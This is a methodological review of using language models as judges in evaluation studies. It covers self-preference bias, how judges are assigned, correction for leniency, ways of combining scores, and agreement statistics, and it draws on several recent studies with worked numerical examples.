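*RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three judge models favored their own guesses by 0.17 to 0.33 points on a scale from 1 to 10. In the paper's game, a model reads a research problem from a published paper and asks up to 100 yes-or-no questions to work out the published solution. The three judges then score its written guess. Gemma 4 31B scored its own guesses 1.51 points higher than the other two judges did. It was also lenient with other models' guesses, scoring them 1.21 points higher, so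 it favored its own by 0.30 points. The difference was 0.33 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.17 for Qwen 3.6.

Gao and colleagues refer to each judge's "own family", but these figures seem to compare each judge's scores for its own exact model with its scores for the other models. If so, they measure self-preference, not same-family preference. All three judges also played the game, so part of each figure may come from the other two judges giving themselves higher scores.

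The researchers then left out same-family judges, including GPT-OSS-120B when the player was GPT-5.4, and the order of the models stayed the same. This check could miss bias because the models were ranked by how much they gained from a hint. If a judge adds 0.3 points to its own guesses both with and without the hint, the bonus cancels out. The rankings from single judges are better evidence that the bias did little harm. GPT-5.4 came first with every judge, and the Qwen judge put Qwen last.

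*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller effect. It tested 22 model configurations (some were the same model with and without extended reasoning) on long Chinese conversations, where a model has to remember, for example, that the user owns a cat before it recommends flowers. GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro checked each answer against a list of requirements, and the score was the percentage met, weighted by importance. After adjustment for the judges' leniency and the tested models' ability, judges scored models from their own families 0.4 percentage points higher on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

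In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether seven models keep following an instruction as a conversation gets longer. GPT-5.4 marked each reply as a pass or a fail, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 200 of the replies again. No judge showed statistically significant self-preference. Zhu and Yuan list GPT-5.4 as both the main judge and one of the seven models, although they state that the main judge never evaluated itself.

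| Study | What the judges scored | Scale | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Reputation in a negotiation | 0 to 1 | −0.013 to +0.013, depending on the family |
| Zhu and colleagues | Lies in a negotiation | Lies per message | −0.078 to +0.063, depending on the family |
| Gao and colleagues | Closeness of a guess to the solution | 1 to 10 | +0.17 to +0.33, apparently for the judge's own model |
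| Ye and colleagues | Requirements met | 0% to 100% | +0.4 percentage points on average, not significant |
| Zhu and Yuan | Instruction kept and request answered | Pass or fail | Not significant |

Converting the figures to percentages of the scale wouldn't make them comparable. A reputation bonus of 0.013 is 1.3% of the scale, but the average scores of the 13 negotiators differed by only about 0.1, so the bonus is more than a tenth of that range. The tasks also differ in how much they depend on the judge's taste. Two judges are much more likely to disagree about whether a negotiator seems trustworthy than about whether an answer recommends lilies to a cat owner.

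### What a small effect can hide

An average near zero can hide a strongly biased judge, as with self-preference in Chae and colleagues' blind test. The four family effects on lies in PieArena average −0.011 per message, but the effect for the Grok judge alone was seven times as large. Ye and colleagues' average also hides some variation, since Qwen 3.6 scored one configuration from its own family higher than expected and another lower.

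A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the sample was too small. If Zhu and Yuan's 200 replies were evenly divided, there were about 29 for each model. They used McNemar's test, which is based only on the replies where two judges disagree. The exact version of the test can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all go the same way. A judge could therefore pass five of its own 29 replies that another judge failed, raising its pass rate by 17 percentage points, without the difference being significant. GPT-5.4 passed about 94% of its own replies in the main test, so a sample of 29 would contain only about two failures for a lenient judge to overlook.

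Ye and colleagues' result is more informative. If their test was two-sided and the errors were roughly normal, p = 0.24 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +1.1 percentage points, so a large average bonus is unlikely on this task. But only six of the 22 configurations came from the judges' families, so the estimate depends on six combinations of judge and subject, however many conversations each covers.

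Even a precise estimate of zero for the own-family effect wouldn't show that the judges are independent, because this kind of regression groups models only by family name. Suppose GPT-5.2 favours GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and also favours another developer's model by 0.3 points because that model learned from GPT text. The regression treats the second model as unrelated, so the extra points given to that model make GPT-5.2 look more lenient in general and make the own-family effect look smaller. And if every judge on the panel overlooks the same fault in a transcript, the regression includes their error in the transcript effect, as though the transcript were good.

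### When to exclude the whole family

Excluding the whole family is sensible when a study has a single judge or when the models' scores are close. In PieArena, the order of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on reputation shouldn't depend on GPT-5.2's scores alone. No developer supplied more than two of that study's eight judges, so excluding a model's family would have left at least six to score it. The study's stable rankings also suggest that a few same-family scores are acceptable in a large and varied panel if the researcher only needs a rough order.

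Gao and colleagues' figures support barring a model from judging itself but provide little evidence about whether to bar other models in its family. Ye and colleagues' result makes it reasonable to keep same-family judges on a panel when the rubric consists of facts that a judge can check. It doesn't justify keeping them for traits such as firmness or honesty, where scores depend more on the judge's taste. Zhu and Yuan's check is too small to support either choice.

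If a researcher can't exclude every related judge, the results on preference leakage suggest excluding judges from the same series first, for example GPT-4 Turbo when the subject is GPT-4o. They also suggest not using a judge to score any model known to have been trained on its text, regardless of developer. If the training data is secret, the researcher can compare the judge's scores for each subject with other judges' scores and look for unexplained differences in the subject's favor, whether or not the subject is from the judge's family. This requires several judges to score the same transcripts.

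Excluding judges from the subject models' family does not address mistakes that models from different developers share. For questions with right answers, a researcher could use Goel and colleagues' measure to choose judges whose mistakes overlap least with those of the subject models. Goel and colleagues had no comparable measure for free text and advised later researchers to develop one.

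## How should judges be assigned and their scores combined?

If no model may score its own interview, the researcher has to decide which judges score which transcripts. That decision can distort the results even when no judge favours any model, because some judges are more lenient than others and the models are not all scored by the same judges.

### Three ways to assign judges

The simplest arrangement uses judges that aren't subjects. Every judge scores every transcript, so a lenient judge raises all the subjects' scores equally and their order stays the same. Yang and colleagues did this in their study of self-preference, where two outside models scored the answers of 20 others. The drawback is that the judges get no scores themselves, and the best judges are often the models readers most want compared.

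Leaving a judge's own answers out of its ranking can change which model comes first. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. A linguist who is a native Igbo speaker graded the models' open-ended answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then graded those of the other seven models. This ruled out self-preference, but it also left Gemini out of the judge's ranking, in which GPT-OSS 120B came first. The linguist had rated Gemini highest, with an average of 4.3 points out of 8, and had given no other model an average above 3.2.

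Alternatively, every model can judge every other model. This needs no outside judges and gives each transcript many scores. Ansari and colleagues had eight models judge one another, and *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) did the same with 20. In both studies, the models also scored themselves.

A cheaper option is a small fixed panel in which each judge skips interviews of itself, or of any model in its family. Contreras's three judges worked this way.

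| Scheme, with ten subject models | Pairs of judge and subject | Do all subjects face the same judges? |
|---|---|---|
| Three outside judges | 30 | Yes |
| Every model judges every other | 90 | No, each misses itself |
| Three of the ten judge all but themselves | 27 | No, three subjects have two judges and seven have three |

### How dropping self-scores can create a false ranking

Suppose models A, B and C give equally good interviews that all deserve a 6. As judges, A adds a point to every score, B is accurate, and C takes a point off. None of them treats its own interview differently. The researcher drops the self-scores and averages the rest:

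| Invented scores (1 to 10) | Judge A (+1) | Judge B (0) | Judge C (−1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Model B | 7 | – | 5 | 6 |
| Model C | 7 | 6 | – | 6.5 |

C now appears to be the best model and A the worst. A comes last because it is the only model not scored by judge A, who is lenient, and C comes first because it is the only one not scored by judge C, who is strict. If the researcher had kept the self-scores, all three models would have averaged 6.

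When every model judges every other, the size of this error is easy to calculate:

false gap between two models = difference in their leniency as judges ÷ (number of models − 1)

The stricter judge gets the advantage. In the example, the gap between C and A is 2 ÷ 2, or one point. The gap would be about 0.29 points with eight models and about 0.11 with 20.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited models that scored exam essays from 0 to 1,000 and found a difference of 219 points between the strictest judge and the most lenient. That is 22% of the scale, equivalent to two points on a scale from 1 to 10.

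Dropping self-scores without correcting for judges' leniency can therefore do more harm than keeping them. With eight judges, a bonus of 0.3 points in one self-score, about the average in the medical study, raises a model's mean by about 0.04. Dropping the self-scores removes this 0.04 but can introduce a false gap of 0.29. The rule against self-judging is still worth keeping, because researchers can estimate leniency and correct for it.

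### Correcting for leniency

One correction is to subtract each judge's average from its scores. In the example, judge A's average is 7, judge B's is 6 and judge C's is 5, so every score becomes 0 and the three models tie, as they should.

This works only because the models are equally good. Suppose they deserve 8, 6 and 4 instead, and the judges are as lenient or strict as before:

| Invented scores (1 to 10) | Judge A (+1) | Judge B (0) | Judge C (−1) | Mean | Deserved score |
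|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Model B | 7 | – | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Model C | 5 | 4 | – | 4.5 | 4 |
| Judge's average | 6 | 6 | 6 | | |

All three judges now have the same average, so subtracting it changes nothing. Judge A's leniency still raises its average, but never scoring the strongest model, itself, lowers it by the same amount. The gap between models A and C comes out as 3 points instead of 4.

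When every model judges every other, subtracting each judge's average from its scores narrows the gaps between models but, apart from random error, doesn't change their order. With a small panel of judges, the subtraction can also reverse the order. Suppose judges P and Q are both perfectly accurate. P scores three models that deserve 9, 8 and 4, so its average is 7. Q scores the model that deserves 4 and two others that deserve 7 and 1, so its average is 4. After the subtraction, the model that deserves 9 gets +2 and the model that deserves 7 gets +3.

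A better correction estimates the models' quality and the judges' leniency together:

score = overall mean + model effect + judge effect + error

This is a simpler version of the regression for same-family preference, with one effect for each model and no term for families. It compares judges only on models that both of them scored. In the table above, judge A gave model C one point more than judge B did, and judge B gave model A one point more than judge C did. If the judge effects must average zero, they are +1, 0 and −1. Subtracting them from the six scores gives model A two 8s, model B two 6s and model C two 4s. The overall mean is 6 and the model effects are +2, 0 and −2, which are the correct values.

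Real scores also contain random error, so these comparisons won't agree perfectly. The regression finds the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors. With only three models, it estimates five independent quantities from six scores, so it will fit well even if the formula is wrong. Eight models give 56 scores for 15 quantities, which tests the formula much better.

Like the regression for families, the correction can't detect an error that every judge makes, such as scoring two points too high. It also assumes that a judge adds the same amount to every score, which is impossible near the ends of the scale, since a judge that usually adds a point can't turn a 10 into an 11.

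Researchers who study human examiners deal with the second limit by using a many-facet Rasch model, which works with the odds of each score instead of the score itself. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to judges that rated summaries from 1 to 5:

log(chance of the next score up ÷ chance of this score) = quality of the text − strictness of the judge − strictness of the criterion − difficulty of the step

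The last term allows the step from 4 to 5 to be harder than the step from 2 to 3. A strict judge lowers the odds of a higher score by the same factor at every step. This takes many points off a middling text but very few off an excellent one, because the excellent text's odds of a top score were already very high. When most interview scores are in the middle of the scale, the simpler regression should give similar results.

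### RADAR

*RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) measured how well chatbots answer questions about public services in 166 countries. GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each had short conversations about 20 services per country, such as renewing an identity card. A panel of only two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, then scored the answers from 0 to 10, mainly on whether they cited official sources and how specific and detailed they were. The paper reports that this panel had a leniency problem.

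The two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not score their own answers, so each was scored only by the other, while GPT-5 and Claude were scored by both. Gemini's average scores were about 1.4 points higher than DeepSeek's for both GPT-5 (8.51 vs. 7.04) and Claude (7.44 vs. 6.10).

The design works for its main purpose, comparing countries. A country's score is the average over the four models. Gemini and DeepSeek each supply all of the other's score and half of GPT-5's and Claude's. Each judge therefore has the same weight in every country's score, and Gemini's leniency raises all 166 scores equally. Jordan and colleagues recalculated the country scores without the judge effect, and the results matched the published scores to five decimal places.

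The leniency doesn't cancel out when models are compared with each other. DeepSeek gets the full benefit of Gemini's leniency and Gemini gets none, which skews a direct comparison by 1.4 points in DeepSeek's favour. GPT-5 and Claude get half the benefit, so DeepSeek's lead over them is about 0.7 points too large. Jordan and colleagues report that this lead falls from 1.13 to 0.42 points after correction.

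DeepSeek's lead seems to disappear when it is compared with GPT-5 alone. The published averages for GPT-5 and Claude have a mean of about 7.3, so a lead of 1.13 means that DeepSeek's uncorrected score was about 8.4. That score came entirely from Gemini, the only judge that scored both DeepSeek and GPT-5, and Gemini gave GPT-5 8.51.

The correction is possible only because both judges scored GPT-5 and Claude. If each judge had scored only the other, nobody could have separated the judges' leniency from the quality of the answers. The correction also assumes that Gemini was as lenient towards DeepSeek as towards the other two models. If Gemini favoured DeepSeek's style, the extra points would look like better answers, and no second judge scored DeepSeek as a check. Jordan and colleagues rightly advise against comparing the models' uncorrected scores. A third judge from another developer, scoring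 all four models, would have helped with both problems.

In another part of RADAR, Jordan and colleagues tested whether AI agents can navigate government websites. They worked through the countries in batches and included Estonia, the United States and Turkmenistan in every batch. If those three countries' scores had varied by more than two points between batches, the researchers would have rerun a batch or adjusted its scores. An interview study could borrow this idea by having every judge score the same small set of transcripts, preferably from models outside the comparison. The judges' scores could then be compared even if the exclusions left them with few subjects in common, and it would be easier to replace a judge halfway through.

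### Mean, median or majority vote

After correcting for leniency, the researcher can combine the scores by taking their mean or their median (the middle score). The mean uses every score but is sensitive to a single unusual one. If five judges give a transcript 7, 7, 6, 7 and 1, the mean is 5.6 and the median is 7. The median is safer if the 1 is a mistake, for example because the judge read the scale backwards. But if that judge noticed a contradiction that the others overlooked, the median discards the most useful score. The judge's reason is therefore worth reading before choosing between the mean and the median.

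Scores need to be corrected for leniency even when they are combined by taking the median. If three judges' scores are consistently offset by +1, 0 and −1, the median is always the middle judge's score, and the other two have no effect. When the middle judge is excluded from scoring its own interview, the median becomes the average of the other two scores, which holds that model to a different standard from the rest.

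Majority voting suits labels, such as DenialBench's "denial", "hedge" and "neither". It treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, so a report should also give the split. Excluding judges can leave an even number, which makes ties more likely, and the researcher should decide how to break ties before seeing any votes.

A majority is also less informative when judges lean the same way. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human and model grading of essays for the Thai bar exam. On three contested answers, one human examiner gave low scores and two gave high ones. Of 26 models, 22 scored like the two high graders, three were in between, and only one came close to the low grader. A random panel of five of these models would have a majority from the group of 22 about 99% of the time. That majority may well be right, but adding more judges would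 make its verdict look almost unanimous even though the human experts were divided.

The *Language Model Council* compared these methods on a larger scale, with models that are now long out of date. In 2024, 20 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote 100 descriptions of personal conflicts, and each model gave advice on all of them. All 20 then judged the advice. Each judge compared every answer with one from a fixed reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B, in both orders. Zhao and colleagues combined the votes on each comparison by majority or by mean, or counted every vote separately:

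| Method | Pairs of models clearly separated | Same choice after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| Average single judge | 53.3% | 49.2% |
| Majority vote | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| Mean | 74.7% | 68.5% |
| Every vote counted separately | 90.5% | 52.3% |

A pair counts as separated if the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. Majority and mean separated pairs about equally well, and both did much better than a typical single judge. The 90.5% for separate votes is probably too high. The judges share some preferences, so treating their twenty votes on the same answer as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow. One shared preference was against short answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose answers averaged 115 words when the prompt suggested a limit of 250, came last.

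Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the whole council did, but leaving out the self-scores hardly changed the ranking, as expected when each model has only one vote in twenty. For the same reason, differences in how leniently judges score have little effect in a group this large.

Few studies need 20 judges, though. Zhao and colleagues simulated smaller panels by drawing judges at random. With 100 dilemmas, a model's rank typically moved by 2.1 places between simulations with one judge, 1.3 places with nine, and 1.0 with 19. Beyond about nine judges and 50 dilemmas, adding more made little difference. The ranking from a hand-picked panel of four correlated at 0.88 with the human raters' ranking, compared with 0.92 for all 20 judges. With only ten or twenty dilemmas, adding dilemmas helped more than adding judges. Most interviews have few questions, so a researcher with a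 limited budget should probably write more questions before adding a fifth or sixth judge.

### Weights learned from the judges' own ratings

Equal weights give a poor judge as much influence as a good one. *EigenBench* instead weights each judge by the score the whole group gives it.

The judge first writes comments on two answers separately, then chooses the one that better fits a written set of values, or declares a tie. It does this in both orders, and if it reverses its choice, the comparison counts as a tie. From many such comparisons, the method estimates how each judge divides its trust among the models, in shares that add up to 1. A generally lenient judge gains no extra influence, because it has only one unit of trust to distribute. The final scores satisfy this equation:

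model's score = sum over all judges of (judge's score × judge's trust in the model)

Because the scores appear on both sides of the definition, the method calculates them iteratively. It starts with equal scores, uses them as weights to calculate new ones, and repeats this until the scores stop changing. Suppose that in one round three judges have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and give a model 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 of their trust. The plain average is 0.4, but the weighted score is 0.33 because the judge that gives the model the most trust has the least weight.

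The equation in *EigenBench* includes each judge's trust in itself. The paper describes the judge as a third model, but its sampling rule allows the judge to be one of the two models being compared. An interview study that bans self-judging would have to exclude those cases and leave self-trust out of the equation.

One test of the method used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Fifteen models judged each other's answers without an answer key, and the ranking they produced was close to their ranking by actual accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match). However, giving every judge equal weight might have produced as good a ranking. Science questions are also a favourable case, since a model that can answer a question correctly can also recognise the correct answer.

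The assumption that a high-scoring model is also a good judge is less safe for traits of character. A footnote in *EigenBench* concedes that plainspoken models may not be better at judging plainspokenness, though kind models are probably better at judging kindness. In the *Language Model Council*, how well a model gave advice was almost unrelated to how consistently it judged or how often it disagreed with the majority, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.12. Consistency and agreement with the majority are not the same as accuracy, but weighting judges by their own scores would not have rewarded either.

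When the subjects are also the judges, a model's rank can depend on which other models are in the study. In one *EigenBench* test of kindness with four models, Grok 4 scored 1501 and GPT-4.1 scored 1482. With two Claude models added, Grok 4 scored 1478 and GPT-4.1 scored 1487. The differences are small and may be partly chance, but Grok 4 could fall behind without any change in its answers. A fixed set of outside judges would avoid this problem.

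Weighting also requires more model requests. Each new comparison takes five: two for the answers, two for the comments and one for the choice.

### Training a correction for bias

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct each judge's bias automatically. Ten models answered the same questions and judged all the answers in pairs, including their own. For each pair, a small neural network measures how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to that question, then adjusts how much the comparison counts and how decisive the win is taken to be. If a judge prefers an answer very similar to its own, the network can give that choice less weight.

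The network learns without human ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained it to bring each judge's scores closer to the average of all ten judges, then tested it on 100 new questions for which they had human preferences:

| Scores | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Single judges, uncorrected | 0.65 |
| Single judges, corrected | 0.81 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.89 |

The improvement from 0.65 to 0.81 is large, but the plain average did even better. A researcher who already has scores from ten judges therefore gains little from correcting each one. The method makes more sense for someone who can run ten judges once, for training, and wants to use a single judge afterwards.

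The method also has drawbacks. The judge has to answer every question itself, which for interviews means interviewing the judge as well. Zhang and colleagues warn that a very good judge may become less accurate when the method pulls it towards the average. If most of the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the correction can reinforce it. The method works on pairs of answers, so it would need changes to correct scores for single transcripts.

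One of their tests is a warning for any method that rewards agreement. When they removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other slightly more than with the full method, but the judges' scores correlated less with human ratings. The correlation fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

For most interview studies, it is enough to have three to five judges from model families outside the comparison score every transcript, and to take the mean. If no such judges are available, each judge skips transcripts from its own family, and the researcher reports the model effects from a regression instead of raw averages.

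### What a report should disclose

Readers can check the scores, and correct them if necessary, only if the report includes the following:

- **The judges:** the exact version of each model and the dates on which it scored. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all five changes of version that the audit tested shifted a judge's strictness, by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and one provider restricted access to a judge during the study.
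- **The assignment:** which judge scored which subject, which pairs the researcher excluded and why, and whether any judge was also a subject.
- **The instructions:** the full rubric, the direction of the scale, and the prompt that the judges received.
- **The separate scores:** each judge's average for each subject before any correction, with the number of transcripts behind it.
- **The combination:** the correction for leniency, the choice of mean, median or vote, the rule for ties, and whether the researcher made these choices before seeing the scores.
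- **The missing scores:** how many times a judge refused or returned something unusable, and what the researcher did about it.
- **The alternatives:** the ranking with and without same-family judges, and with each judge left out in turn.

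## How far do judges agree with each other and with themselves?

Scores can be unreliable even when no judge favours any model. The subject model may answer differently in a new session, the judge may score the same transcript differently on a second reading, and two judges may disagree about one transcript. Researchers need a different kind of repetition to measure each source of variation.

### What to repeat

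| What the researcher repeats | What stays the same | What the spread of scores measures |
|---|---|---|
| The interview, in a new session | Questions and judge | Changes in the subject model's answers, plus the judge's inconsistency |
| The judging run | Transcript, judge and prompt | The judge's inconsistency |
| The judging, with a different judge | Transcript and prompt | Disagreement between judges, plus their inconsistency |

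Many judging runs on one interview cost little, but they can't replace more interviews. The reason is easiest to see with variance, which is roughly the average squared distance from the mean:

variance of the average = session variance ÷ number of interviews + judging variance ÷ total judging runs

Suppose the variance in scores between a model's interviews is 4, about the same as for model A's three invented runs, which averaged 4.5, 8.5 and 6.5. The judge adds a variance of 1 each time it scores. If it scores one interview ten times, the variance of the average is 4 + 0.1 = 4.1, so the average is typically off by about 2 points. If it scores ten interviews once each, the variance is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the typical error is about 0.7 points. Even scoring the single interview a thousand times would leave the variance above 4, because the judge would be rescoring the same conversation, which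 may have been unusual.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, used real scores to compare ways of assigning judges to answers. Five models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench ten times each, and the same five models scored every answer. The researchers then simulated studies limited to five judging runs per question. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulations when one judge did all the scoring, 27% when all five judges scored the same answer, and 20% when each judge scored a different answer to the question.

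Collecting new answers to the same questions helped less with the stronger models, whose answers varied less. The estimated variance between answers to the same question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude, the variance between questions was 0.39, so new questions would have helped more than new answers to the same questions. Interviews may be less stable than MT-Bench, because a model under pressure can keep its position in one session and abandon it in the next.

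The choice of judge mattered more than either. In a study with one judge and one answer to each question, the choice of judge accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's average score. Averaging over 80 questions removes most of the other variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of a judge who is strict on every question. Some of the judge effect was probably self-preference, because the five models also scored themselves.

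Judges tend to disagree with each other more than with themselves, as they did in the emotional-support study by Huang and colleagues. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation across three judges was two to four times that across ten runs of the same judge.

A judge can be stable on most items and erratic on a few. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the judge's majority verdict. For the median pair, the rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight pairs per judge exceeded 20%. The order of the two answers also changed between runs, so some reversals may reflect a preference for one position rather than chance. Making the judge always choose its most likely words reduced the inconsistency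 but did not eliminate it.

Yagubyan estimated that a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. That figure comes from older judges choosing between closely matched answers, so it is a poor guide to how many runs an interview needs. A researcher could instead run each judge three times on every transcript and add runs only where the scores differ.

### Agreement beyond chance

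When judges assign labels, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of transcripts to which two judges give the same label. It is misleading when one label is very common, because even judges who labelled at random would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, as Goel and colleagues' measure of similar mistakes also does.

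Suppose two judges label 100 transcripts:

| Invented counts | Judge C: denial | Judge C: none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge B: denial | 10 | 5 |
| Judge B: none | 5 | 80 |

The two judges agree on 90 of the 100 transcripts, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each judge uses "denial" 15 times and "none" 85 times. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the transcripts. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The lower figure is a useful warning, because the judges agree on only 10 of the 20 transcripts that at least one of them marked as a denial.

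Kappa also depends on how common the labels are. If both judges had marked denial in 45 transcripts and no denial in another 45, and had disagreed on the other 10, with each marking denial in five, raw agreement would still be 0.90 but kappa would be 0.80. A report should therefore also give the counts. Yagubyan's two judges chose the same winner for 76% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.51.

For scores from 1 to 10, a measure should treat 7 and 8 as closer than 2 and 9. The intraclass correlation does this by calculating how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between transcripts. It has two main versions:

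absolute agreement = transcript variance ÷ (transcript variance + leniency variance + error variance)

consistency = transcript variance ÷ (transcript variance + error variance)

In an invented example, judge B scores three interviews with model A 4, 8 and 6, and judge C scores them 5, 9 and 7. The transcript variance is 4 and the leniency variance is 0.5. The error variance is 0 because C always scores exactly one point higher than B. Consistency is therefore 4 ÷ 4, or 1, and absolute agreement is 4 ÷ (4 + 0.5), or about 0.89. Consistency is enough if every judge scores every transcript and only the order matters. The researcher needs absolute agreement if some models have different judges or if there is a fixed pass mark, such as 7.

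Both versions depend on the transcripts as well as on the judges, so the same judges get lower values when the models they score are more alike. For example, with an error variance of 1, consistency is 0.8 if the transcript variance is 4, but 0.5 if the transcript variance is 1.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how large this problem can be with a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.52 for both Haiku's verdicts and the correct ones, although 4.7% of Haiku's were wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

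A low coefficient therefore doesn't prove that a judge is bad, and a high one may come from transcripts that are easy to score. Readers need to know how widely the scores were spread to interpret either result.

### Agreeing on the order but not the score

How much judges agree depends on what the researcher compares. In RADAR, Jordan and colleagues' study of chatbots' answers about public services, Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 6,594 responses from 0 to 10. The judges' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.48 for absolute agreement and 0.62 for consistency. They were within one point of each other on 48% of responses and within two points on 73%.

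The two correlations imply that about 48% of the variance came from differences between responses, 23% from some judges being more lenient than others, and 29% from other disagreement. Correcting for leniency would bring the judges' scores closer, but they would still often disagree about a single response.

The judges agreed most on whether a response cited official sources. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.61 for this criterion, 0.37 for specificity and 0.27 for depth. For a fourth criterion, transparency, 98.9% of responses got the maximum score, so near-perfect raw agreement would mean little.

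When Jordan and colleagues averaged the scores by country, the two judges ranked the 166 countries almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Each average covers about 40 responses that both judges scored, so the responses that Gemini overrated tend to offset those it underrated.

This result is about countries and doesn't show that the judges would rank many models alike, since they had only two models in common. Gemini put GPT-5 ahead of Claude by 1.07 points and DeepSeek by 0.94, so they nearly agreed on the gap despite their difference in leniency. An interview study might find similar agreement if it averages many transcripts per model. But averaging cancels only disagreements that vary from one transcript to the next, so it wouldn't correct for a judge that always marks one model down for its tone.

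### Judges of job interviews

Agreement is harder to interpret when the answers are much alike. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from July, tested nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of job interviews. The judges rated ten sample answers from a popular online guide, each to a different question, such as how the candidate handled a failure. They rated the answers for software engineering jobs on five grades from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", 10 to 50 times under each set of conditions. The answers describe a job candidate's past work, so the results are only indirect evidence about interviews on a model's own behaviour.

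The judges used little of the scale. Of 4,600 ratings, 77.2% were "Leaning Hire", 14.0% "Leaning No Hire", 8.4% "Hire" and 0.43% "Strong Hire". No judge chose "No Hire". By a standard measure of spread, the ratings varied about as much as if the judges had used only two grades, equally often. The preprint calls this "scale collapse", but all ten answers came from one guide to good answers and may have been similar in quality. A fair test would include both terrible and excellent answers.

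The preprint also reports large differences in how reliably the judges repeated their ratings, with intraclass correlations from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. These figures depend on how widely each judge spread its scores:

| Judge | Answers with the same grade in every repeat (best and worst run) | Standard deviation between questions | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
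| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% and 60% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% and 20% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% and 10% | 0.26 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4-mini repeated its grades far more often than Gemini 3 Flash, but its intraclass correlation is less than half as high. It gave nearly every answer the same grade, so there was little variance between answers, and even rare changes in its grades made up a large part of the total variance. Gemini 3 Flash often changed its grades but distinguished more clearly between answers. The preprint labels GPT-5.4-mini's reliability "poor", which accurately describes how well it tells candidates apart but not how often it changes a grade.

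Different judges often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of judges and corrects for chance, was 0.52, below the 0.67 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. On the questions about tough feedback and conflict, GPT-5.4-pro always chose "Leaning No Hire" and GPT-5.4-mini always chose "Leaning Hire", so repeating the scoring with either judge alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

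Judges from the same family didn't always agree. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro ranked the ten answers very differently for senior jobs (a correlation of 0.31), while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different families, ranked them similarly (0.87). But two Gemini models correlated at 0.94 and two Claude models at 0.89, so the low agreement may be specific to GPT-5.4. With only ten answers, all these correlations are rough estimates.

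The preprint's design doesn't support its claim that identical answers got ratings two grades apart depending on the type of question. Each question had its own answer, so the judges may have been reacting to differences between the answers.

### Length, wording and harshness

Judges that never score their own responses can still be influenced by features unrelated to the trait they are scoring. Yagubyan cites Stureborg and colleagues (2024), who found that a response's length and formatting influence judges. The judges in the *Language Model Council* were biased against short answers.

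A researcher can reduce differences in length by asking every subject model for answers of, say, 150 to 200 words. Setting only a maximum isn't enough, because a model may write far less, as one did in the council's study. The researcher can also correct the scores for length statistically, but this can remove real differences too. Among Zhu's science answers, those with more sentences tended to contain more of the required claims (a correlation of 0.63), so a judge that scored them higher was partly right.

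To test for the bias directly, the researcher can pad some transcripts with sentences that add nothing and see whether their scores rise. There is little evidence on how well any of these remedies works for interviews.

Verdicts also depend on how the judge's prompt is worded. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Zhu points out that repeated runs with one prompt measure only the judge's random variation, and that a judge that gives the same verdict every time may still depend heavily on the wording.

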